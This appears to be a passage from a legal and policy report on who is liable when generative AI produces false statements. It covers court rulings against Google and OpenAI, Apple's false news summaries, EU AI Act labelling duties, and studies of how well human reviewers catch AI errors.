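Both routes require customers to know how often a model will be wrong in their own line of work, and most have no good way to find out. Many of the standard tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued, so a model can score well and still often give made-up answers. A small organisation also can't negotiate much, though a government or a large bank might be able to.

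Developers' standard terms tend to shift responsibility to users. In a court filing about its 2023 terms of use, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a tool for generating "draft language". Users had to verify and revise the text and "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published". A notice under the text box warned that ChatGPT might give inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

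Those terms are reasonable for a leaflet or a newspaper article, because somebody can check the draft. They don't suit a customer-service bot, whose answers go straight to the customer. They also don't give an expected error rate, which a deployer would need to decide how much checking to pay for.

In late 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each offered certain paying customers an indemnity against copyright claims over AI output, meaning a promise to cover their legal costs and damages. The indemnities did not cover false statements, so the clinic in Hamm could not have used one to recover its costs. The difference is partly understandable, because a developer chooses its own training data and a copyright problem there could affect every customer, while the harm from a false statement depends much more on how the customer uses it. But the indemnities also show that developers will accept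 a legal risk when it might otherwise cost them sales, and worries about invented citations don't seem to have threatened sales in the same way.

Insurers could do some of this work, since they see claims from many deployers and could charge less to those that use a more accurate model. In the example, an insurer covering all 1,000 organisations would have a strong reason to demand the fix. Some insurers have begun selling such cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

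Other insurers prefer to exclude the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and defamation connected with generative AI from a business's general liability policy. An exclusion gives the deployer a reason to be careful, but it puts no pressure on the developer, because the insurer no longer cares which model its customer uses.

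### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Contracts don't help people who have none with the developer or the deployer. The claimants in the German case against Google were a publishing house and one of its companies. When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, meaning "scam". In January 2026, searching for the two together produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes", followed by a claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The overview also described subscription traps and included advice on dealing with them.

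The overview had connected the publisher with unrelated companies. One of the linked sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still brought up much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

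Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages has to act only after somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. In its judgment of 28 May 2026, however, LG München I held Google directly responsible for its AI overview, because the overview answered the question in its own words and order and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The judges added that Google had introduced the AI and that nobody else could influence its algorithms.

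Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. A publisher can't defend a false headline by pointing to that article. The judges also said the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. The judges in Hamm had said something similar about the clinic's chatbot.

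Earlier German rulings had protected search engines partly because nobody could use the internet without them. The Munich judges thought people could manage without AI Overviews, since the search links were still there. They also pointed out that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone, whereas a search engine usually can't check whether someone else's website is accurate.

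Their most persuasive argument is that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer to the victim for a false statement that took some effort to disprove. The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false claims.

The ruling is an interim injunction, which the court granted on documents and a sworn statement without a full trial. It forbids Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards no damages. The court refused to ban two claims because the publisher had not shown that one was untrue and the other did not appear in the overviews. By the time of the hearing, Google's overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges still saw a risk of repetition, because Google could not rule out that its system would produce the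 old claims again.

Google said on 12 June that it would appeal a German ruling that it is liable. In Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), the company says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors".

Vetrugno sees the judgment as part of a trend, along with rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. That conclusion is too broad, because the rulings rest on different statutes and at least two of the rulings were still open to appeal. A Berlin court also reached the opposite result four days after the Munich judgment, in a case where a perfume company had complained that Google's AI texts recommended cheap imitations of its scents. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison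 of the two cases, reports that the Berlin court did not regard the texts as Google's own use of the company's trademarks.

SKW Schwarz thinks the two rulings can be reconciled, and it is probably right about the results. The Berlin texts stayed close to the ordinary search results and linked a source for each statement, while the Munich overview contained invented connections. The Berlin court also applied trademark law, which has a different test from the law on reputation that the Munich court applied. The courts' descriptions of Google are harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges wrote that Google does not steer the content of these texts and only creates the technical conditions for them (reprinted in Beckmann, 2026, *Generieren von KI-Suchzusammenfassungen stellt keine markenmäßige Benutzung dar*). The Munich judges relied on Google's influence over the system.

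The Munich judgment leaves open what a developer owes when somebody else deploys its model. The judges mentioned both Google's control of the algorithms, as developer, and its decision to offer overviews to the public, as deployer. Because Google held both roles, they had no reason to say which mattered more. If a travel website wrote its hotel summaries with Google's model, the reasoning in Hamm would make the website responsible. A hotel defamed by the summaries could try to use the Munich remarks about algorithms against Google, but those remarks wouldn't settle whether Google was responsible too.

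A 2025 copyright ruling from the same court has a similar limit, because OpenAI was also running its own product. The court held OpenAI liable after ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online collection of judgments, those who operate a language model are liable for infringing output because they control what happens. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts don't count as provocation. The entry lists an appeal.

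### Walters and Starbuck

The Munich court, like the one in Hamm, could order the defendant to stop without deciding whether anyone had been careless. American defamation law requires fault, which makes claims against developers much harder.

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT made up a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation, as quoted by the ABA Journal. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, found out within about 90 minutes that this was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial.

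*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that the judge gave three reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor, each sufficient on its own. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, because Riehl had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

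The second reason matters most for developers. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes the judge's answer that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took". This objection is sensible because, if some false output is unavoidable in a model that answers most questions, calling every error negligent would amount to banning the product.

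But the judge reached that conclusion on one-sided evidence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters offered no opposing expert. Walters also gave no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done, so the judge had no alternative design to compare with the real one. Goldman notes that relying on industry practice is also a problem because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard it has to meet.

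The Walters case is also a poor guide to what happens when somebody believes the output, because Riehl checked it, as OpenAI told users to do in its terms, and found that the accusation was false. If he had printed it, Walters would have had a stronger claim of injury and could obviously have sued Riehl as well.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, appears to have a stronger case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he first sued Meta over its chatbot and later dropped the case. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false claims that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case in *Starbuck v. Google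 LLC*.

The main difference from Walters is that Starbuck says he warned Google. By his account, he complained publicly in December 2023 about false statements by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and a Google employee tried unsuccessfully to help him. He also alleges in his lawsuit that Google's legal department received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. A company that gets a letter about a false statement and does nothing is in a much worse position than one that only knows its product makes mistakes.

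Some of Starbuck's other evidence is very weak. He relies on Google's own AI for his claims that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. A chatbot that can invent a criminal record could have invented these claims too. Google made a similar point about the user figure, and Adams replied that the allegation only had to be possible at this stage, under a Delaware pleading standard that is lower than the federal one.

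The ruling therefore does little to settle whether Google is liable. Adams did not decide what effect Google's disclaimers had, because the court had no evidence of their wording or of who saw them. The judge did not know what was in the two letters either. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the court did not have to rule on that.

If the case goes further, it may show whether a warning is enough to make a developer responsible. The Munich judges also considered this kind of rule, and said that even if Google had to check an overview only after a complaint, it had received one by email and another through its own form, and had not checked. Such a rule is fairly practical for false statements about a named person or company, because the developer then knows what to look for and can block it. It would not have prevented the invented books in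 Deloitte's report, since nobody could have warned OpenAI about titles that did not exist until its model produced them.

### Apple's false alerts under the BBC's name

Apple's news summaries caused a problem that neither the agency argument nor the usual contracts were designed for. In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature in the UK that used AI to condense several phone notifications into one. In December the feature combined some BBC News alerts into a summary that falsely said Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. In January 2025 another summary said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final.

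Both false headlines appeared beside the BBC's name and logo, although the BBC's own alerts were accurate. The BBC had not chosen the software and could not read the summaries before its audience did. Anyone who held the organisation named on the page responsible for the words would have blamed the only party that had done its job properly.

Apple built the feature, decided to apply it to news and put it on people's phones, so it alone was responsible. After the BBC complained, Apple promised to make it clearer when a notification was an AI summary. Clearer labels would have helped readers blame the right company, but the headline would still have been false. In mid-January Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, and later brought them back as an option with a warning.

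The law firm whose article Google's overview cited in the Munich case was in a similar position to the BBC, although the overview did not appear under the firm's name. Both had published something accurate, and a technology company's software attached a false claim to it. In the invented example, nobody's accounts would include the loss to an organisation like the BBC, so neither the deployers nor the developer would spend anything to prevent it. Golden Vape, the e-cigarette seller with the automated advert, could at least take down its listing, whereas the BBC would have had to stop sending news alerts to iPhones.

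## What do laws now require of organisations that use generative AI?

Most of the rulings described so far rest on laws older than generative AI. Legislators have also written rules for AI itself, and the most detailed ones for deployers are in the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires deployers to help their staff understand AI, supervise certain high-risk systems and label some of what they publish. None of these duties requires a published text to be true, and the Act provides no compensation for people who relied on a false one.

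### Staff training and high-risk uses

Article 4 of the Act covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty also covers other people who operate AI on the organisation's behalf, such as freelancers.

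The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in its preamble that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The new wording is easy to satisfy. A company that gives its staff a suitable course has probably complied, even if an employee later publishes an invented citation. The Act's list of fines also leaves out Article 4, so any penalty would have to come from national law.

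Article 26 is much more demanding, but it covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for selecting job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits, as well as safety components in products such as lifts. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report risks and incidents, and tell people when AI was used in a decision about them.

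Deployers were originally due to start doing this in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes. Legislators said they postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

Few of the failures in this report involved systems that would have counted as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions and advertising, and the list of high-risk uses doesn't include a general chatbot that drafts leaflets or formats footnotes. The question that West Midlands Police put to Copilot would probably have fallen outside the list too, despite the serious consequences, because the list covers specific police tasks, such as assessing the reliability of evidence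 in criminal investigations. But an employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, and so take on heavier duties, under the rules on changed purposes described in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

### Which pictures and texts need a label?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts. The omnibus did not postpone this requirement, though it gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks in their output. Deployers can't rely on those marks to meet it, because the audience must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools.

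The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. On its page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. An advertiser may therefore have to label a realistic image of a model or a meal even if neither exists. New York's advertising law, by comparison, covers only performers.

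Wettbewerbszentrale's *Kennzeichnung KI-generierter Inhalte*, a guide from a German business association that polices unfair competition, applies this to sample pictures. It recommends a label for a lifelike picture of a woman on a beach in a swimwear advert, but not for a cartoon version or for a picture of Big Ben wearing a hooded sweatshirt. On that reasoning, Just Eat would have had more need to label a believable picture of the wrong breakfast than the picture of the sausage in a glass of cola. The association warns that no court has settled the question, and that judges may limit the duty to pictures likely to influence people's behaviour. Until a court does settle it, the association advises companies to label when in doubt.

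Deployers must also disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic or satirical works, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the credits. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the ordinary labelling rules apply to videos that both inform and entertain. It also thinks the duty applies to deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see the content, including those who post deepfakes on the open internet. Read literally, that would include an American campaign's deepfake video about an American senator, although a European regulator seems very unlikely to pursue such a case.

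The rule for text is narrower. A deployer must label AI-generated or AI-altered text only if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Such matters include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and the environment, as well as economic, scientific and cultural developments that people might reasonably debate. The rule does not cover novels or most advertising copy.

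Article 50(1) separately requires a chatbot's provider to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that deploys a bot may have this duty too. Wettbewerbszentrale gives the example of a firm that buys a chatbot, names it "Uwe" and puts it on its website. The association considers that firm responsible as the provider. The rule is meant for bots like Cursor's "Sam", which customers could easily have taken for a person. The association also advises against describing a bot as "supported by AI", because that could also describe a human customer service agent who uses AI.

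### The exemption for reviewed text

A deployer does not have to label a public-interest text if the text has gone through either human review or editorial control, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Under the European Commission's standard for the review, people with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control requires someone, such as an editor-in-chief, to have and use the power to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. It is not enough to correct the spelling, have an editorial policy or get another AI system to check the text.

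The text also loses the exemption if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. This is a sensible precaution, since Deloitte's team in Australia used AI just before delivering its report, and errors may have entered Newfoundland's Education Accord after submission. An organisation that wants to keep the exemption should finish any AI formatting before the last human check.

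Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the contact details of whoever holds it should be easy to find. A newspaper or a ministry will normally meet this condition without doing anything new, but an anonymous website that posts AI-written news would have more trouble.

The exemption makes sense if a label is meant to warn readers that nobody has checked the text. Readers have less need to know how an article was drafted if an editor has verified it, and labelling every text that AI had touched would make the label much less informative. But many readers care who wrote an opinion column even when its facts are right, and the exemption lets publishers leave a reviewed column unlabelled even if AI wrote it. Readers also can't tell a reviewed text from an unreviewed one whose publisher ignored the law, because neither has a label.

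### A reading list and a policy paper

Suppose that after 2 August 2026, a newspaper in an EU country prints an AI-written summer reading list that none of its editors has read, and a ministry there publishes a draft policy with invented sources. The real cases, in Chicago and South Africa, happened earlier and outside the EU.

| Question | Newspaper's reading list | Ministry's policy paper |
|---|---|---|
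| Did the organisation use AI under its own authority? | Yes, if its staff made the list | Yes, if its officials used AI |
| Did AI generate or alter the text? | Yes | Yes, at least the references |
| Did the organisation publish it to inform the public? | Yes | Yes, even as a draft for comment |
| Is it about a matter of public interest? | Doubtful | Yes |
| Did a competent person check the substance? | No | No, if nobody verified the sources |
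| Does somebody hold editorial responsibility? | Yes, the publisher | Yes, the ministry |
| Does the law require a label? | Only if a list of books is a matter of public interest | Yes |

It is unclear whether the reading list would need a label. An article about a dispute over a literary prize would cover a cultural development that people debate, but a list of novels for the beach seems closer to the product descriptions that the Commission leaves out, so the newspaper could probably print it without a label. If a regulator disagreed, editorial responsibility alone would not exempt the newspaper, because the exemption also requires a review and nobody reviewed the list.

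If the newspaper bought the list from a syndicator, as the *Chicago Sun-Times* did, it would not be the deployer. In the Chicago case the most likely deployer was Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer, since the syndicator did not know about the AI either. Any duty to label the list would have fallen on him, although he had the least control over how the page looked. The Commission expects deployers in such a chain to make reasonable efforts to make sure readers see the label, for instance through a contract, but a freelancer who is hiding the use of AI from a client is unlikely to do that.

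The policy paper is plainly about a matter of public interest, but it is harder to say what counts as a review. If officials went over every argument in the draft but never opened the bibliography, they would probably fail the Commission's test, which requires fact-checking and mentions the trustworthiness of sources. The test does not say how many facts they must check. If they had looked up all 67 sources and wrongly passed one, the exemption would probably still apply, because it requires them to review the text but does not require the text to be correct.

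The ministry would have to label only the part that AI produced. In theory, it could comply by labelling a list of invented sources "AI-generated". But anyone who had to write that label would presumably check the references first, which may be the rule's most useful effect.

If a consultancy wrote the paper and decided for itself to use AI, the consultancy would be the deployer. Confidential advice to a client needs no label, because it isn't published. The text duty could apply once the ministry publishes the paper on its website, and the consultancy would need to tell the ministry beforehand that it had used AI.

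### Who enforces the rules, and with what fines?

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They can fine a company that breaks the labelling rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a publisher with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* gives a higher limit of €35 million or 7% for banned practices. The omnibus adds making intimate images without consent to the banned practices from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

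The ministry in the example might pay nothing, because each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined. The EU's own institutions and agencies can be fined up to €750,000. If ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published another report with faulty footnotes and unlabelled AI-generated text that nobody had checked, it could be fined for the missing label but not for the footnotes.

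Anybody can complain to an authority about a missing label, but the Act gives them no compensation. Wettbewerbszentrale believes that a breach can also violate Germany's unfair competition statute, which would let competitors and associations seek a court order to stop it. The consumer association in the Hamm case used the same statute against the clinic's chatbot.

A breach of the text rule may be difficult to prove, because an authority would have to show both that AI wrote the text and that nobody reviewed it properly. The publisher usually holds the evidence for both.

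### The code of practice on labelling

The Act does not specify the design of the label. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), which independent experts completed in June, sets out the details for organisations that choose to sign it. Signatories must use a label built around the letters "AI", and the EU offers free icons that add the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included such a word.

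A signatory has to place the label where people will see it without clicking on anything. In a video, the label must appear at the start, after any advertising break and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that someone who sees only a clip may still notice it. An audio deepfake needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning. For text, the label can go near the headline. The faint label on the Senate Republicans' video of James Talarico would probably not have met this standard.

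Signatories also promise to make their staff aware of the rules and to add missing labels when someone reports them. To use the exemption for reviewed text, signatories not already subject to media standards need a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the review staff and procedures. News organisations can rely on their existing procedures.

But the code does not require signatories to document the review of each text. This saves them a great deal of paperwork, though it also means that an authority investigating a suspicious article may find a good policy and no record of whether anyone followed it. A careful ministry would record who checked the sources and when, since that would be its best evidence if somebody complained.

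About 190 organisations had signed the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* by the end of July, according to the European Commission's web page on the code. The deployers among them include Getty Images, Lufthansa and Iberdrola, a Spanish energy company. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but authorities will mainly check whether signatories are following the code. Other deployers have to show that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions.

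The code also states that the label is meant to tell people where content came from, not whether to trust it. A false article still complies with Article 50(4) if it is labelled correctly.

### American laws against blaming the AI

Two American states have addressed the argument, which Air Canada seemed to make, that a chatbot is responsible for its own statements. In civil cases, California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously.

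The law still allows other defences. A defendant can argue that its AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault, as when a deployer blames the developer or the developer blames the deployer. If the clinic in Hamm had been in California, it could not have argued that its bot acted on its own, but it could have argued that the invented titles were unforeseeable.

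AB 316 also creates no new right to sue. A customer like Jake Moffatt would still have to prove negligence and a loss, and a claimant like Mark Walters would still have to prove fault. The main effect of AB 316 is that claimants don't have to argue about a defence that the tribunal in Moffatt had rejected without much difficulty.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, is narrower. A business that breaks one of the consumer protection laws enforced by a particular state agency can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. This would cover a shop whose chatbot misdescribed its goods, but not a newspaper that defamed someone with an invented quotation.

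Utah also requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Legislators narrowed this requirement in 2025, and an ordinary business now has to disclose its use of AI only when a customer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in certain high-risk conversations, such as those involving medical or financial advice.

### What the EU's product liability rules cover

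The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume some of these points when the technology makes them too hard to prove.

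The previous directive, from 1985, defined a product as a movable thing, which left doubt about whether it covered software that people download or use online. The new one explicitly covers software, and its recitals include AI systems. The reasoning is that a patient injured by a faulty program for calculating insulin doses should have the same rights as one injured by a faulty pump.

Unlike the labelling rules, this directive is aimed mostly at developers and suppliers. An organisation that only uses a chatbot is not its manufacturer, but it can become one by presenting the software as its own product or by substantially modifying it.

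The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as Moffatt's overpriced tickets, or damage to reputation, such as Robby Starbuck's. Only individuals can claim, so Deloitte's client in Australia could not have claimed under a law like this either.

These limits are reasonable because a manufacturer must pay under the directive however careful it was, and few developers could predict or insure against the financial losses that a false sentence can cause. A defective product can injure only the people who come into contact with it, whereas a single false sentence can cost thousands of readers small sums or one company a fortune. Legislators therefore left such losses to contract, negligence and defamation law, where liability generally depends more on what the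 defendant promised or did wrong.

Even a physical injury may fall outside the directive if it came from bad information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. The new directive's recitals similarly say that information is not a product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would rely on those recitals and the injured person would reply that the defect was in the software, but the directive doesn't make clear which argument would succeed.

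A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's output. That would have helped people suing a company that said, as the clinic did, that nobody could tell why its bot went wrong. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims that require proof of fault therefore still depend on each country's own law.

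### Did public failures lead to these laws?

The dates mostly don't support the idea that public failures with generative AI led to these laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft already required labels on deepfakes. It proposed both liability directives in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The failures in this report involving newspapers, consultancies and chatbots can't have prompted those proposals.

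The labelling duty for text is more plausibly a response to these failures, because negotiators added it later and the Act became law in June 2024, after the troubles at CNET and *Sports Illustrated*. But the Act's recitals on transparency refer generally to deception, impersonation and fraud, and mention neither publication. The code of practice followed because the Act required one.

The omnibus shows that failures don't always lead to stricter rules. Nine months after Deloitte's refund, EU legislators loosened the duty on staff AI literacy and postponed the duties on high-risk systems. They did cite the spread of "nudification" apps as a reason for the same law's ban on intimate images, but they didn't cite a particular scandal.

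Utah's law does not mention the Air Canada decision, and the text of AB 316 names no incident. Utah's governor signed the state's law four weeks after the decision, but that timing is weak evidence that one led to the other. The decision quite possibly had some influence on AB 316, which came more than a year and a half after it, when lawyers were citing it widely.

The link to particular incidents is much clearer for some of the narrower rules. California's election deepfake laws were partly a response to Christopher Kohls's video, and Australia's finance department rewrote its consultancy forms after the Deloitte affair. A department can change a form in weeks, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to pass.

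## Do human review and disclosure work?

Under the EU's labelling rule, publishers of AI-written text on public matters can either have a person review it or tell readers that AI wrote it. Most of the newsroom codes, contract terms and court rules of the past three years also rely on review, disclosure or both. Experiments suggest that people miss many of a machine's mistakes and that disclosure does little to help readers find them. Reviewers catch more mistakes when they compare the text with its sources.

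### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced group rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

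Biro and colleagues (2025) tested the review of AI-written text instead of ratings, which is closer to an editor's job. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians could edit a draft before "sending" it. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal adequately with the errors. Three quarters of the physicians still considered the drafts safe.

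If those results carried over to a real clinic, physicians would catch about a third of the errors. If 1,000 drafts contained ten serious mistakes, about seven would still reach patients. That is better than no review, but a hospital that tells patients "a doctor checks every message" implies much more protection than that. The study was small and simulated, so the rate may well be different in practice.

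Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied how people behave when they miss errors. They had 77 people recruited from two universities do three kinds of task with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give false information. In one task, participants had 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word article. The chatbot's version of the article contained 11 altered facts, which it maintained even when a participant objected.

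In a trip-planning task, the people who kept the most errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept the fewest pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summary and trip tasks, some participants read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot, but the researchers never saw this among those who relied on it most. This doesn't prove that reading first prevents errors, because conscientious people may both read first and check more. The participants were also short of time and under instructions to use the chatbot, as many employees are.

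### Reading for sense and checking sources

A reviewer can check whether a text is plausible and consistent, or can compare each claim with its source. The first method works poorly on text from language models because they are so good at producing plausible sentences. An invented book with a sensible title and a real scholar's name doesn't look suspicious, and Deloitte's trained team in Australia failed to catch such books.

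Expert readers do not seem to offer much protection against false citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which neither the lawyer who filed nonexistent rulings nor the trial judge caught them. The judge relied on them in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

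Errors are also rare enough to make reviewers complacent. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study in which AI summaries of clinical records contained hallucinations in 1.47% of cases, or about one in 68. After reading fifty good summaries, a reviewer has little reason to read the next one more carefully.

Looking up a citation depends much less on alertness, because the reviewer either finds the source or doesn't. The obstacle is mostly time. ENISA's report had 492 footnotes. At two minutes each, confirming that the sources exist would take about 16 hours. At ten minutes each, checking whether they support the claims attached to them would take 82 hours. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified AI output, 51% said sometimes and 11% said never. The 38% is probably too high, since people tend to exaggerate their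 diligence.

Some errors escape even a full check of the citations. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors of commission, such as a misquoted ruling, from errors of omission, such as a relevant ruling that the software missed. A reviewer can find errors of commission by looking up the cited sources, but can find omissions only by redoing the research, because nothing in the text points to them. Having the source open helps if there is just one. In a study of clinical text, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

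That paper also compared the two ways of reviewing, using AI models as the reviewers. The models checked AI-written notes of medical consultations against the transcripts to find omissions. The best of eight designs that judged each note as a whole caught 8.3% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete ones. A system that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Human reviewers may respond differently, but a list would at least stop them from skipping items without noticing. It would not make them thorough, since even the better system missed three quarters of the faulty notes.

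### Have sanctions stopped fake citations in court?

Perhaps people would check more carefully if they faced a penalty for not doing so. Court filings are a good test because lawyers had a duty to check their citations before chatbots existed, and judges can punish them directly.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim in New York against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, they submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He fined them partly because they had defended the citations after others questioned them.

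Fake citations continued even after the ruling became famous. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with them. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, who aren't bound by a lawyer's professional duties, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

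Some of those lawyers submitted more fakes after a warning. In LeTennier, a New York appeal, a lawyer's papers included 23 fake citations, many of them filed after the lawyer learned of the problem. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty for the fake ones, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. In June 2026, Masnick of the technology site Techdirt described a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer, the chair of the firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that some quotations were false and removed only the quotation marks, leaving the wrong account of the cases in place.

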